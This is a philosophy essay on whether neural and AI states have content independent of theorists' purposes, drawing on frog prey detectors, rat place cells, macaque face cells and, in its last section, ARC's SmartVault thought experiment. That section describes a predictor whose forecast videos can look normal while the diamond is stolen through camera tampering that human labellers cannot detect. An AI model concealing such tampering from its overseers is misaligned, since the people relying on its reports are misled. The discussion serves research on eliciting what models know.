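Neander, in *Why I'm Not a Content Pragmatist*, complains that most philosophers have ignored what biologists learned after 1959. In toads, recognizing prey involves T5-2 cells in the optic tectum, a part of the midbrain. These cells fire rapidly when something long and thin, within a certain size range, moves lengthwise, as a worm does. A cricket can set them off, and so can a small mouse if the toad is large, but a stunned cricket dragged sideways normally doesn't. A strip of cardboard moved lengthwise also sets them off, so the philosophical question of whether the toad is then wrong remains.

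### A project for each content

Egan doubts that anyone can settle the dispute without saying what they want to explain. In her 2020 chapter, she suggests that a theorist who wants to explain the frog's role in its environment will probably choose "fly," while one who wants to explain how its visual mechanisms work may prefer "small dark moving thing." She also writes there that "fly" emphasizes what normally causes the state, while "frog food" emphasizes the nourishment that follows from it. In January 2026, answering a reader's question about her book, Egan said that "frog food" suits a theorist who is explaining how the process contributes to the frog's survival and well-being.

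Neander thinks that most of these projects don't require the animal to represent anything in particular. An ecologist can call something the toad's prey even if the toad has no concept of prey. A biologist can explain how the toad stays fed by saying that it recognizes a certain visible pattern and that edible creatures around it display that pattern often enough. Only someone explaining a cognitive capacity, such as the toad's vision, has to get the content right. A theory of vision should mention visible features before invisible ones such as nutritional value.

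In the comments below Neander's paper, Egan agrees that the capacity being explained mainly determines the content, and that a theorist of vision will assign visual contents. This is a large concession, because if only projects about cognitive capacities count, the ecologist's "fly" is no longer a candidate, and purposes can vary less than the frog example suggests.

The content might still vary with the choice of capacity. Neander replies that different capacities usually add to a content without competing with it. The toad's T5-2 cells also indicate roughly where the wormlike thing is and send signals that start the toad turning toward it. The toad can be right about what is there and wrong about where it is, so these are two parts of one content. "Fly" and "frog food" do compete, because representing a poisoned fly is correct if the content is "fly" and mistaken if it is "frog food."

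Neander also considers the possibility that two methods of explaining the same capacity are equally good in the long run but support different contents. She says the state might then really have one content relative to the first method and another relative to the second. So content could depend on an explanatory approach and still be real, which is why she doubts that Egan's view is a distinct alternative to the views it rejects.

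### Near and far, fly and fly stage

"Fly," "frog food" and "small dark moving thing" all describe an object in the pond, but they don't explain why the frog's state should represent that object rather than the pattern of light on its retina. Light from the fly forms the pattern, and the pattern makes the cells fire, so the state correlates with the pattern at least as well as with the fly. Philosophers call the fly the *distal*, or far, cause and the pattern the *proximal*, or near, cause. If an experimenter projected the same pattern into the frog's eye with no object in front of it, the snap would be a mistake on all three distal readings but not on the proximal one. The same choice arises between a diamond and its image on a camera.

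According to Egan, theorists usually prefer the far cause because it helps them explain how the animal succeeds in its environment. She doesn't claim that the far cause has a stronger connection to the state.

W. V. O. Quine imagined speakers of an unknown language who say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit appears. A translator could take the word to mean a rabbit, a brief time slice of a rabbit, or an attached part of a rabbit. Likewise, the frog's cells might represent a fly, or only a *fly stage*, which is a brief time slice of a fly. Egan says that we choose "fly" because theorists write in public language, which sorts the world into flies rather than fly stages.

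This problem matters less than the other two for judging mistakes. Whenever a fly stage is in front of the frog, so is a fly, so no snap is accurate on one reading and mistaken on the other. In contrast, the choice between near and far causes affects whether a snap at the projected pattern is a mistake, and the choice among the three distal descriptions affects whether a snap at the bead is one.

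### Looking for a relation that needs no purpose

Many philosophers want the content of the frog's state to be independent of what anyone is trying to explain. They therefore need a relation between the state and the fly that they can describe without mentioning meaning or anyone's interests.

According to informational theories, roughly, a state means *fly* if flies cause it. But beads also cause the frog's state, so it might equally mean *fly or bead*, and then the frog is never wrong about beads. Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, illustrate it with a horse that, in poor light, triggers the state that dogs normally trigger.

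Fred Dretske proposed a learning period during which only the right kind of thing causes the state, so if another kind of thing causes it later, that is an error. Fodor proposed that errors depend on correct cases and not the reverse. On his account, beads can set off the cells only because flies can, but flies would still set them off if beads didn't.

Egan objects that everything along the causal chain seems to meet such conditions. If only flies cause the state during the learning period, a flylike pattern on the retina also causes it each time, so the theory hasn't yet singled out the fly. She also points out that Fodor's final version needed three conditions, which she finds somewhat unintuitive, and still left at least Quine's problem unsolved. More conditions could eventually narrow the candidates to a single content, but she thinks the theory might then be so elaborate that nobody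 could see why the relation it describes should determine what a state means.

Teleological theories rely on biological function instead. A state means *fly* if its natural function is to indicate flies. This allows for error, because something can fail to perform its function without losing it, as when a diseased heart fails to pump blood. Millikan developed this approach in 1984, and Neander and others have since proposed their own versions.

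Egan complains that these theorists can't agree on the function of even the simplest detectors. The frog's ancestors survived by catching things that were at once flies, food and small dark moving objects, so evolutionary history seems to support all three answers. A detector of fly stages would have fed them equally well. A theorist who chooses the function that makes for the best explanation brings in the interests that the theory was supposed to do without.

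These objections show that existing theories have gaps, but not that the gaps can't be filled. Neander calls inferring the second claim from the first "the argument from despair," and Egan says she is agnostic about whether such a theory will eventually succeed. Orlandi adds that even if we can't say exactly what the toad's neurons represent, it doesn't follow that they represent nothing, or that our interests determine what they represent. The toad's state may have a real content that is less precise than any of our words for it.

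### Shea's unmediated causes

In *Representation in Cognitive Science*, Shea makes the most detailed recent attempt to determine what the frog's prey detector represents. He begins with *task functions*. A task function is an outcome that a system produces across a range of inputs and conditions, and that a designer intended or some process has *stabilized*. Natural selection stabilizes outcomes that help a species survive and reproduce, and learning stabilizes outcomes through feedback. An outcome can also be stabilized by helping an individual organism stay alive.

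A state correlates with many conditions, so Shea needs to select among them. In the definition that Egan quotes, the relevant correlations play "an unmediated role in explaining" how the system performs its task, and the state takes part in an algorithm. If state R carries this kind of information about condition C, then R represents C.

The cells' correlation with little black things explains the frog's feeding only if we add that little black things in the pond are mostly nutritious flying objects. Their correlation with nutritious flying objects explains it with nothing added. Since the correlation with blackness explains feeding only by way of this second correlation, Shea concludes that the cells' state represents a nutritious flying object.

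Egan replies that there are too many objective correlations. Flies cause the cells to fire, and so do small dark moving things and nutritious flying objects. None of these relations is more direct than the others. An explanation that mentions nutrition looks more direct only because Shea has already described the task as getting nutrients. On her reading, Shea selects a content by relying on theorists' preference for simple, transparent explanations.

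Shea replies that this confuses correlation with the causes of stabilization. His test concerns which conditions caused the behavior to become established. Suppose a rat sets off from a spot in a maze that happens to have a black dot on the floor, reaches food efficiently and learns to repeat the route. The rat's position helped it get to the food and the dot didn't, even though a state that correlates with one will correlate with the other. Similarly, the volume of everyday objects may correlate with their mass, but their mass is what tips a scale. When a frog swallows a fly, the fly's black color doesn't help the frog survive. Real causes are causes regardless of whether mentioning only them makes an explanation easier to follow, though it may.

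This is a good answer to the charge that Shea merely prefers simple explanations, because it rules out "little black thing" without asking what anyone finds useful. He admits that it may not decide between "fly" and "flying nutritious object," because it is unclear which is the cause. He also admits that in a real animal such an early signal usually serves several purposes, which would favor a content such as "little black thing."

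But his test identifies only what made the behavior persist. What makes the cells fire is a separate causal question with an equally objective answer. The frog responds to the bead, which isn't nutritious, so being nutritious can't be the property that triggers the cells. Neander bases her description of the toad on what the cells respond to and arrives at "wormlike," while Shea bases his on what the behavior achieved and arrives at nutrition.

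To choose between them, we need a reason why one set of causes should determine content. Shea's reason is that content should help explain why behavior succeeds when a representation is correct and fails when it isn't. Neander's is that content should help explain how the animal processes what it sees. These reasons are very close to the two purposes Egan described. Shea can still insist that his set of causes forms a real pattern in nature and that "representation" is the right name for it. If he is right, the frog's state has the content he assigns to it, but a scientist studying the cells' responses would have little use for that content.

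### What a purpose can't change

Egan limits what a theorist can choose. In Egan's example, nobody could interpret a system's states as representing the Dow Jones stock index unless those states rose and fell with the market. Barring a miracle, that would require a causal connection to the market, which the frog lacks.

Correlation is not sufficient either, because the theorist must also explain how the system uses the state in the capacity under study. A frog's cells may well fire more often on warm afternoons, when more flies are about, but unless that correlation helps explain how the frog catches prey, "warm afternoon" is a poor choice of content for them.

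For the frog, the choice is therefore limited to a few conditions that occur together in its normal environment and help explain why it snaps. Which one we choose depends on our purpose, and that choice settles what counts as a mistake in the unusual cases where only some of the conditions hold.

### Does purpose shape the theory as well?

Wolfgang argued that a theorist's interests shape the theory proper as well as the gloss, and he used Egan's frog example against her. Someone could describe the events inside a frog in purely physiological, chemical or thermodynamic terms, he said, so calling some of them a "prey-catching mechanism" already interprets them. Egan answered that an explanation needn't contain content just because its target does.

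*Content Pragmatism Defended* (Coelho Mollo 2017) similarly supports her view. Scientists choose a task to explain, such as a rodent's ability to find its way, and that choice guides their search for a mechanism without committing them to the claim that the mechanism's states really have contents.

The frog shows why Egan can keep the distinction. Suppose an ecologist, a physiologist and a vision scientist each list the facts that matter to their project. The ecologist writes that flies are common at the edge of the pond, the physiologist writes that digested flies supply energy, and the vision scientist writes that the cells respond to small dark moving things. Their lists reflect different interests, but we can combine them without contradiction. We can't combine their glosses this way. If one says that the state represents a fly and another says that it represents a small dark moving thing,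 then the same firing at the bead is both mistaken and accurate, unless we specify which gloss we mean.

Wolfgang's objection still has some force against Egan's talk of success. She says that the theory proper explains the successful exercise of a capacity, and the occasional failure. But whether snapping at a bead is a failure depends on whether the capacity is catching food or detecting movement. Shea makes a related objection to her view, that correlations alone don't explain why some outcomes count as successes. To keep her theory free of such choices, Egan would have to state the outcome itself, such as "the frog swallowed a fly," and use the word "success" only when describing what the theorist set out to explain. That seems possible, but the theory proper would then explain less than her phrase suggests.

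### How much is left without a purpose

The theory proper does establish what Egan calls "directedness." Chirimuuta's *A "Left Sellarsian" Response to a "Right Sellarsian" Proposal* quotes a passage from Egan's book saying that directedness "doesn't yield determinate content and correctness conditions." The frog's activity is directed at something in its surroundings regardless of what anyone wants to explain, but a gloss is needed to say that the thing is a fly and that responding to the bead is an error.

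*Deflationary Realism* (Coelho Mollo 2020) defends a cautious form of realism. It treats talk of representation in the brain as a model borrowed from public representations such as maps and signs, and it accepts that the model idealizes and fits imperfectly. Applied to the frog, this would presumably mean that "fly" describes something real but makes it more precise than it is. This view attributes more of the content to the frog itself than Egan does, and less than Shea, who thinks that causes alone determine nearly all of it.

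Fictionalists deflate content the most. They treat "the cells represent a fly" as a useful fiction, much as a physics teacher might talk of electrons as tiny planets. In *Fictionalism about Neural Representations* (2013), Mark Sprevak saw the appeal of this view, which lets scientists keep a useful way of talking without first explaining how a brain state comes to mean anything. But he argued that fictionalism doesn't escape the problem of explaining meaning, and that fictional representations can't explain what cognitive science needs them to explain. *Predictive processing and the representation wars*, a later defense of fictionalism, offers the beginnings of a reply by suggesting that representations might be indispensable for understanding a system without existing in it.

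Egan rejects the fictionalist label because fictional objects can't cause anything, whereas the frog's cells cause its tongue to move. She can also answer Sprevak's complaint about explanation, because her explanations rely on vehicles and correlations, which are real. Her position resembles fictionalism only in its account of content.

The most serious difficulty for Egan's account is that it uses scientists' purposes to fix content, and those purposes already have content. As Neander points out, wanting to explain a frog's vision is a mental state about vision. In 2015 Egan could reply that she was describing only how cognitive scientists assign content. But in the 2026 summary of her book, she says that mental states in general have meaning only relative to a gloss, and a scientist's purposes are mental states. If each purpose needs a gloss, and each gloss needs a further purpose, it is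 hard to see where the series stops.

Chirimuuta suggests a way to stop it, though the solution creates a problem for Egan. Scientists restrict themselves to causes from the outset, so the absence of meaning from their explanations doesn't show that people's thoughts lack it. One can treat the content of a frog's cells as a gloss and still hold that the scientist who studies them really wants to know how frogs see.

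## Place cells and face cells: whether neuroscience needs content to explain

The frog's cells have been a philosopher's example since 1959, so a critic could fairly ask whether Egan's account fits current neuroscience. William Bechtel and Johan Heemskerk each argue that it doesn't, Bechtel from research on the cells that help rats navigate and Heemskerk from research on a population of cells in macaque monkeys that respond to faces.

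### Cells that fire in one place

In the 1970s, researchers discovered neurons in the rat's hippocampus that fire mainly when the rat is in one part of its surroundings. These *place cells* led to the discovery of *head-direction cells*, which fire when the animal's head points a certain way, and *border cells*, which fire when the animal is beside an edge of its enclosure.

Bechtel (2014), in *Investigating neural representations*, argues that we can make sense of this research only by supposing that it aimed to find out what the cells represent. Once researchers took a cell's firing to represent a location, they could ask where the brain gets that information and what it does with it, and these questions led them to look for other kinds of cell. He also thinks the word "represent" should be taken seriously because much of the brain's work is to control the body, and a controller needs information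 about the thing it controls and about the surroundings. On his view, researchers set out to discover content rather than adding it at the end as a gloss.

Egan replies that the researchers' achievement was to work out which conditions in the environment make a cell fire and how the firing helps control the animal's later behavior. After that, she writes, "the theoretical heavy lifting is done," and saying that the cell represents a place is a convenience. She agrees, much as she does in her exchange with Mace and Roskies, that an early guess about content can guide the search.

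The experiments fit her description well. When experimenters added a wall to an enclosure, parallel to an existing one, border cells began to fire beside the new wall too. When they removed the walls, leaving a drop at the edge of the floor, the cells kept firing there. Saying that the cells represent borders rather than walls leads to the same predictions as saying that borders make them fire whether or not there is a wall.

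Other experiments examine what the activity does for the animal. Bechtel describes one in which John O'Keefe and Lynn Nadel cut the fornix, the main pathway into and out of the hippocampus. The rats could no longer learn to find water that was always in the same spot, though they did somewhat better when a light marked it. Dudchenko and Taube gave animals a task that rewarded correct choices. The head-direction cells typically shifted the directions at which they fired, and the animals chose correctly only when this happened. Later work from the same laboratory found a less consistent relation between these cells and behavior.

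Bechtel compares claims about representation to identity claims in science. Researchers propose such claims early, build a research program around them, and would eventually find it perverse to be told they had found only a correlation. This comparison would count against someone who thought correlations were enough. But Egan's account also includes what the firing controls, and the fornix experiment is evidence of that control.

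Egan does not specify when a cell's firing is wrong. Suppose that while a rat is out of the room, someone moves all the landmarks a quarter of the way around it, and when the rat returns, the locations where its place cells fire have shifted with them. The cells now misrepresent the rat's location if they represent fixed spots in the building, but not if they represent spots relative to the landmarks. If researchers already know what causes the firing and what the firing causes, choosing between these contents won't help them predict where the rat will go next. Bechtel is right about how the scientists describe their goal, and having to redescribe it for them is a small disadvantage of Egan's account, but he hasn't found a result that her version fails to explain.

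Egan answers a related objection from Michael Rescorla in the same chapter. Bayesian theories of perception treat seeing as using uncertain evidence to estimate what is probably out there. Rescorla argues that these theories sort mental states by what they estimate, such as the shape of an object, so content is part of the explanation. Egan replies that the theories mostly don't specify the inner structures, or vehicles, that do the estimating. Until someone finds the vehicles, nobody can tell whether the theory will still need the contents. Her critics therefore need to produce a case in which researchers have recorded the vehicles, written down the function, and still have to sort the states by content. Heemskerk thinks the face cells are such a case.

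### Reconstructing a face from 205 cells

Macaques have several *face patches*, areas of the brain's temporal lobe in which many cells respond much more strongly to faces than to other objects. In *The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain*, Chang and Tsao (2017) investigated what a single cell in these patches responds to. They located the patches in two monkeys with brain scans and then recorded from 205 cells, 106 in the middle patches and 99 in the anterior patch, which is further forward.

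They first needed a way to describe faces with numbers. They used photographs of 200 people from a database and marked 58 landmarks on each one by hand, including points around the eyes, nose and mouth. The positions of the landmarks gave the *shape* of the face. Then they warped each picture until its landmarks sat in the average positions. They called the remaining variation among the pictures, such as differences in skin texture and tone, *appearance*.

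Chang and Tsao used principal component analysis, a standard statistical method for finding the combinations of features that account for most of the variation in a data set. They kept 25 combinations for shape and 25 for appearance. The most important one for shape, for instance, changes the hairline, face width and eye height together. Each face thus became a list of 50 numbers, and they could turn any reasonable list of 50 numbers into a realistic face. They generated 2,000 new faces this way and showed each one for 150 milliseconds, three to five times per cell.

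On average, a cell responded significantly to about six of the 50 dimensions. Most cells in the middle patches responded more to shape, and most cells in the anterior patch responded more to appearance. The rule for combining the dimensions was the same in both places. *Temporal multiplexing of perception and memory codes in IT cortex*, a later study of how monkeys' brains respond to familiar faces, writes it as

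r = c · f + c₀,

where r is the cell's response, f is the list of numbers that describes the face, c is a list of weights called the cell's *axis*, and c₀ is a constant. The dot means that one multiplies each number in f by the matching weight in c and adds up the results.

In two dimensions, if the cell's axis is (2, 1) and we ignore the constant, a face at (3, 1) gives a response of 2×3 + 1×1 = 7. A face at (2, 3) gives 2×2 + 1×3, which is also 7. The two faces may look quite different, but no one could tell from this cell's firing alone which of them the monkey saw. A second cell with a different axis could respond differently to the two faces.

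Chang and Tsao tested this prediction. While recording from a cell, they calculated its axis and made new faces for that cell, some varying along the axis and some at right angles to it. In 22 cells, the response varied only about 8.5 percent as much at right angles to the axis as along it. This counts against an older idea that some of these cells fire for particular individuals. A model in which each cell prefers one face, and fires less the further a face is from it, explained about 42 percent of the variation in responses to faces that the researchers had held back for testing. The axis model explained about 57 percent. Because the cells are noisy, no model could have explained much more than 70 percent.

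A rule this simple can also be used in reverse, to predict a face's 50 numbers from the cells' firing rates. The researchers worked out the conversion from the responses to 1,999 faces, then predicted the numbers for the one face they had left out. With all 205 cells and 40 faces to choose from, the prediction was closest to the right face about 75 percent of the time, compared with 2.5 percent for guessing. They also drew the predicted faces and asked people which of two faces each drawing resembled more. People picked the one the monkey had seen 88.3 percent of the time, and 69.6 percent of the time when the wrong option was the closest match among 39 other faces.

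Rossion and Taubert (2017), in a commentary also titled *The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain*, reject the press's claim that this result cracks the code for recognizing individuals. They question how new and complete it is, pointing out that researchers had long suspected that face recognition depends on populations of cells, and that hardly anyone had seriously proposed one cell per face. Heemskerk's argument depends only on the more modest finding that two groups of cells follow the same rule but respond to different features.

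### Heemskerk's case for content

Heemskerk (2025), in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, accepts Egan's two conditions for content to belong to the theory proper. Content must be *essential*, meaning that the theory sorts states into kinds partly by their content and that a change in content would be a change to the system itself. It must also be *naturalistic*, meaning that a relation between the state and the world determines it, independently of the theorist's interests. Heemskerk argues that the content of the face cells meets both conditions.

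He begins with how Chang and Tsao sort the cells. Every cell computes a dot product, so the function doesn't separate the two groups. Location doesn't either, because some cells in the middle patches respond mainly to appearance and some in the anterior patch respond mainly to shape. That leaves the features the cells respond to, which are features of faces out in the world. Chang and Tsao write that the patches differ in "the axes being encoded" and not in the coding scheme.

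The claim that the cells compute the same function is mistaken if we identify a function by its arguments and values, as Egan does. Doubling and tripling are both multiplication, but they are different functions because they give different results for the same number. Similarly, in the two-dimensional example, a cell with axis (2, 1) responds to the face (3, 1) with a 7, and a cell with axis (1, 2) responds with a 5. We can therefore sort the cells by the functions they compute, without mentioning what the numbers stand for.

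Heemskerk anticipates this objection. He answers that no mathematical principle determines which numbers appear in a cell's axis. They depend on how the cell responds to features of faces, and if we leave those features out, we haven't explained how the monkey recognizes a face. That is true, but no mathematical principle explains why an animal should have Marr's edge filter either, and Egan handles that case by adding facts about the environment.

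His answer does expose a difficulty for Egan. The list f in the equation describes a picture as the experimenters measured it. Nobody has recorded a set of inner states that carry those 50 numbers to the cell, and Chang and Tsao can only suppose that earlier stages of vision produce something like them. So the function isn't the kind of environment-neutral description of the mechanism that the Laplacian of a Gaussian was supposed to be, and one can't write it down without talking about hairlines and skin. Egan would have to say that the equation is a very precise statement of a correlation between outside conditions and firing rates, which places it in the ecological component. I think she can say this, but then she can't keep her neat division between the function and the facts about the environment.

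### A change to the system itself

Content is essential to a system only if changing the content would change the system. Egan gives no general test for what counts as changing the system, so Heemskerk supplies one. On Heemskerk's test, a change counts if it affects what the system does when it exercises some capacity, such as recognizing faces, or how the system does it.

Heemskerk applies the test to an imaginary case in which all faces become as flat as a mannequin's, and a certain sound occurs wherever a certain facial shape used to be. The cells that responded to the shape now respond to the sound, and the areas they send signals to can make use of it. If the monkey can no longer recognize faces, what the system does has changed. If it still can, it does so by a different method, and scientists will need a new theory of how the cells encode the world and how later areas read them. Heemskerk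 concludes that changing the content has changed the system in either case.

In the second outcome, he says the mathematical function must change too, since the cell's axis now describes a profile of sound. This conflicts with his case study. If a new axis makes a new function, then the shape cells and the appearance cells already compute different functions, so they are not an example of cells that only content can distinguish. If a new axis doesn't change the function, then replacing shape with sound doesn't change it either, and the case is like Egan's edge filter, which computes the same function in an ear as in an eye.

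Heemskerk could drop the claim about the function and rely on the rest of the test. But besides content, the thought experiment changes what faces are like, what the receptors respond to and what makes the cells fire. Egan can cite all of these as causes of the difference in the monkey's behavior. To show that content matters in its own right, Heemskerk would have to change it while keeping the causes and correlations the same. His account rules that out, because he holds that the causes and correlations determine the content.

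### What the rest of the brain can read

The more valuable part of Heemskerk's argument concerns the naturalistic condition. A face cell's firing correlates with countless things, including hands, which usually accompany faces but have nothing to do with recognizing them. Egan leaves the theorist to choose a content from among these correlates. Heemskerk argues that limits on what the system can encode, and on what later stages can decode, already rule out most of them.

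He illustrates the limit on encoding with an example from Neander. Something is *grue* if it is seen before 2040 and is green, or seen after 2040 and is blue. Until 2040, a cell that responds to green things responds to grue things just as reliably. But a grue detector would need a way to detect blue, a clock, and a mechanism that switches from green to blue in 2040, so an animal without these can't be detecting grue.

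To see the limit on decoding, imagine a neuron that fires 50 times a second at green and 100 times a second at blue. A scientist with an electrode and a calendar could use it to detect grue by checking whether the rate jumps at midnight on the right day. Now suppose that the neurons it feeds respond to any rate above 50 as they would to 50. The scientist can still tell green from blue by recording from the first neuron, but the animal can't use that neuron to tell them apart, and the difference in its firing will never affect what the animal does.

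Heemskerk takes the general point from de-Wit and colleagues, who argue that neuroscientists tend to study what an experimenter can learn from brain activity when they should study what information the rest of the brain can use. He also cites an experiment by Grootswagers and colleagues, in which only some of the information researchers could decode was statistically related to what people then did.

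He draws three principles from this for finding studies in which content is part of the theory. The researchers should have a hypothesis about what the system itself can decode. They should describe the content in technical terms that allow precise experiments. The capacity they want to explain should involve dealing with something outside the animal.

Chang and Tsao's work defines "shape" exactly, in terms of landmarks and principal components, but gives no exact definition of "face". Under the principle about technical terms, Heemskerk therefore classes the statement that face cells represent faces as a gloss. So the contents he defends are ones that an ordinary person wouldn't think to ask about, and he mostly agrees with Egan about the contents that people do ask about.

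His account also bears on what the toad represents. Flies make it more likely that a toad will feed, but the toad may only be able to decode the presence of little black dots. If so, his account supports a content much like the one Neander defends, but it doesn't rebut Shea's reasons for preferring nutrition.

I don't think Heemskerk refutes Egan. He uses "content" to mean a correlation that the system is equipped to pick up and act on. Egan already includes the correlations in the theory proper, and her reply to Bechtel includes the cell's role in controlling behavior, so Heemskerk is applying the word "content" to facts she already accepts as part of the theory. Egan does exclude from the theory a single condition under which the state is accurate, but neither of the two requirements Heemskerk sets out to meet calls for an account of error.

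He would probably answer that this asks too much. Scientists can often model one neuron with several mathematical functions, and nobody rejects the functions for that reason. He says content need only be as determinate as any other testable posit. This seems reasonable for neuroscience, since researchers can ignore a difference between two contents that never affects an experiment. It is less reassuring to someone who has to decide whether a particular answer is true, when it would be true on one content and false on the other.

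### Decodable information and information in use

The difference between what an observer can decode and what the system uses is real, whatever it is called, and Egan's account depends on it as much as Heemskerk's does. An observer can *decode* a condition from a state if some procedure recovers the condition from the state better than guessing would. A system *uses* that information if changing the differences in the state that carry it would change the system's later processing and what it goes on to do.

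Chang and Tsao's reconstructions are a clear case of decoding by an observer. The researchers combined responses from cells they had recorded one after another, whereas a brain would have to use cells firing at the same time. The monkeys earned juice for keeping their eyes on a spot and had no reason to tell one face from another. Chang and Tsao think later brain areas could easily read features from a code this simple, and they may well be right. But Heemskerk acknowledges that someone still has to test whether the brain retrieves the same information the researchers did.

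Newer recordings from Tsao's laboratory make the question harder. In *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*, Shi, Bi and colleagues (2026) showed three macaques well over a thousand faces and 1,392 other objects, and recalculated each cell's axis every few milliseconds. For about the first 100 milliseconds, a face cell responds to faces along much the same axis as it does to other objects, one suited to detecting whether a face is present. Then, within about 20 milliseconds, the population switches to new axes that are better for telling faces apart. In the middle patch they studied, 62 percent of the cells clearly reversed their response to the main features that separate faces from other objects. The switch didn't happen when the monkeys looked at objects without faces.

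The 2017 study counted spikes between 50 and 300 milliseconds, a window that spans the switch. When Shi and colleagues trained a decoder on early activity and applied it to late activity, or the reverse, it completely failed to reconstruct the face. The same firing rate in the same cell therefore goes with different features at different times. An experimenter can handle this by training a separate decoder for each period. A later brain area that read the cells with a single fixed set of weights would get very different information before and after the switch, and nobody yet knows how such areas read them.

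Researchers generally have to interfere with a system to find out what it uses. Cutting the fornix was a crude way to do this. Shi and colleagues cite experiments in which stimulating the face patches distorted the appearance of faces but not of other objects. Such results are good evidence that the activity matters to seeing faces, though they don't show which of the 50 dimensions matter. People who train probes to read properties from a neural network's activations likewise still have to show which of those properties the network uses.

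Suppose they closed it, and we knew exactly which differences in a cell's firing the rest of the brain responds to. We would then know how to group the cell's states. The neurons that respond to 100 spikes as they do to 50 put those two rates in one group, as the motor's threshold did with the voltages of the three-range circuit. But each group would still correlate with more than one condition in the world, and later neurons receive only the firing, so they have no separate access to the face that could settle what the firing is about.

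Chang and Tsao also showed profile views of faces while recording from 46 cells in the anterior patch, and found that a cell's preferences for appearance were much the same from the side as from the front. The two views cast very different patterns on the retina, so it would be odd to say that the cell represents one particular pattern of light. This is a reason to prefer a far cause, the face, to a near one, the light on the retina, and it doesn't depend on anyone's purposes.

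Every face in these face-cell experiments was a picture on a screen. The cells' responses were therefore wrong on every trial if they represent the features of a real face in front of the monkey, but right if they represent the features of any face or picture of a face in view. The monkey only has to look at a spot to get juice, so its behavior would be the same under either interpretation, as would the activity of every neuron that receives input from these cells.

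## The SmartVault predictor and the missing diamond

It matters a great deal to a vault's owner whether a predictor's inner state represents a diamond or a picture of one, because a thief can take the diamond and leave the picture. This differs from the case of the monkeys, who were unaffected by whether their cells represented faces or pictures of faces.

Christiano and colleagues call their imaginary vault the *SmartVault*. An AI system operates its sensors and its actuators, the devices that act on the room. The system considers many possible plans. For each plan, the predictor forecasts a video, and a second model trained on people's judgments scores that video. The system then carries out the plan with the best score.

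### Taking the labels off a Bayes net

For their main test case, Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor reasons with a *Bayes net*, a set of variables, or nodes, joined by arrows that show which variables depend on which. Each node has a table of how probable each of its values is, given the values of the nodes that point to it. To make a forecast, the predictor sets the nodes for the first part of the video and for the planned actions to their known values. It then computes the probability of every combination of values for the other nodes, including the node for the rest of the video. If it forecasts a normal picture because a robber will tamper with the camera, the tampering has to show up somewhere in these probabilities.

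A real trained network would be much messier, but a predictor might work this way at least some of the time. The worst-case requirement therefore rules out any method that fails in this case.

They suggest that one node might stand for "Is the diamond in the room?" and another for "What is the voltage on this wire?" Training would produce nodes without these labels, such as a node 4127 that has two values and a table linking it to nodes 88 and 3051. Anyone who labels node 4127 "diamond in the room" has interpreted it and, in Egan's terms, added a gloss. Removing the label wouldn't change any of the predictor's forecasts.

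Michael Rescorla would object to this, because he holds that Bayesian theories sort mental states by what the states estimate. In a passage that Egan quotes, he treats the mathematics as less fundamental, because the numbers depend on our choice of units. A width of 10 inches is also 25.4 centimeters, and the person who sees it makes the same estimate either way. By this reasoning, node 4127 is the kind of state it is because it estimates whether the diamond is in the room, and the table of numbers is only our way of writing the estimate down.

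Egan's main answer to Rescorla was that the theories he describes don't yet specify the inner structures. She can't say this about the SmartVault, because ARC's example specifies the nodes, the tables and the calculation. She says this kind of case would settle the matter, and it supports her, because we can tell any two nodes apart by their places in the net without mentioning diamonds.

She also argues that Rescorla is wrong about units. We can say that a mechanism follows Bayes' rule without committing ourselves to inches, just as we can say that a device adds without committing ourselves to base ten. Suppose the odds that a node is on are 9 to 1, and new evidence is three times as likely if the node is off. The odds fall to 3 to 1, so the probability falls from 90 percent to 75 percent. This calculation would be the same in any units, and even if the node were about rain.

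Rescorla could correctly reply that we can't judge whether 90 percent was a sensible starting point until we know what the node is about, but this concerns how good the estimate is. Even if 90 percent were a foolish starting point, the predictor would make the same forecast for the same kind of reason.

### The argument in four premises

We can now combine Egan's account with ARC's idea that explanations determine knowledge:

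1. We can explain every forecast by the function the predictor computes, the way it computes it, and the correlations between its states and the vault. The explanation doesn't need to mention what any state represents.
2. Whatever explains the forecasts settles what the predictor knows.
3. The predictor knows that the diamond is gone only if something in it has the content that the diamond is gone.
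4. The facts in the explanation are compatible with more than one content, and only a gloss, chosen for some purpose, selects one of them.

It follows that what the predictor knows is relative to a gloss.

The claim about explanation is hard to deny for the Bayes net. Reviewers of Shea's book raised a similar point, that the properties he uses to determine content could explain behavior without any mention of content. In his reply, Shea lists this among the most challenging points they raised.

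He could accept this and still deny that explaining the forecasts settles what the predictor knows, since on his view a state's content also depends on why training kept it. But this might not help the vault's owner find the diamond, even if the resulting content depends on nobody's purpose. Training rewards the predictor for matching the camera's images, and the diamond contributes to that success only through the image it causes. A theory that bases content on whatever contributes most directly to the predictor's success could therefore imply that the predictor's states represent images.

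ARC could also give up the idea that explanations determine what a model knows, as Paul Christiano suggested when he called "know" a waypoint that the project could skip. The argument would then no longer apply to ARC, but ARC would need another way to specify what the reporter has to report.

### From an inner state to a whole predictor

The premise about content assumes that a predictor knows something by having a part with the right content. We don't usually think about knowledge this way. We say that a frog knows where the fly is, or that Anna believes it is raining, without knowing what is going on inside them.

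According to Orlandi, Egan (2025) argues in the chapter "Belief and Its Linguistic Representation" that commonsense psychology is a shallow theory, which makes no commitments about how the brain realizes beliefs. She had held a similar view since *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* (Egan, 1995), where she argued that everyday psychology puts no substantive constraints on accounts of the mind's inner structure. On this view, to say that Anna believes it is raining is to say that she has some "causal complex," a set of causes of her behavior, and to pick it out with the sentence "it is raining," though nothing in her head has to resemble that sentence.

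The premise is therefore too strong for Egan if it requires the predictor to have a separate state that means "the diamond is gone." A weaker premise would require only that the predictor contain some set of causes we can pick out with that sentence. The conclusion still follows from the weaker premise, because Egan regards picking out causes with a sentence as another way of glossing them.

Everyday attributions are much less arbitrary than this suggests, because people do so many different things. Anna takes an umbrella, shuts the window and tells her son to wear boots. If we said she believes that a street cleaner, not rain, wet the street, we would not expect her to take the umbrella. The predictor only forecasts videos, and we expect it to forecast the same video whether we say it knows that a picture is covering the lens or only that the camera will show a diamond.

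People also correct one another. In *Author's Reply to Mazviita Chirimuuta*, Egan describes commonsense psychology as a way to attribute causes to behavior, which people also use to judge whether behavior is rational and to make it more rational and therefore more predictable. If a child says that it's pouring and goes out without a coat, somebody will object. Training a reporter is a little like this, because the labels make its answers closer to what people would accept. But people can label only the runs they understand, so they haven't corrected its answers about tampering they can't detect.

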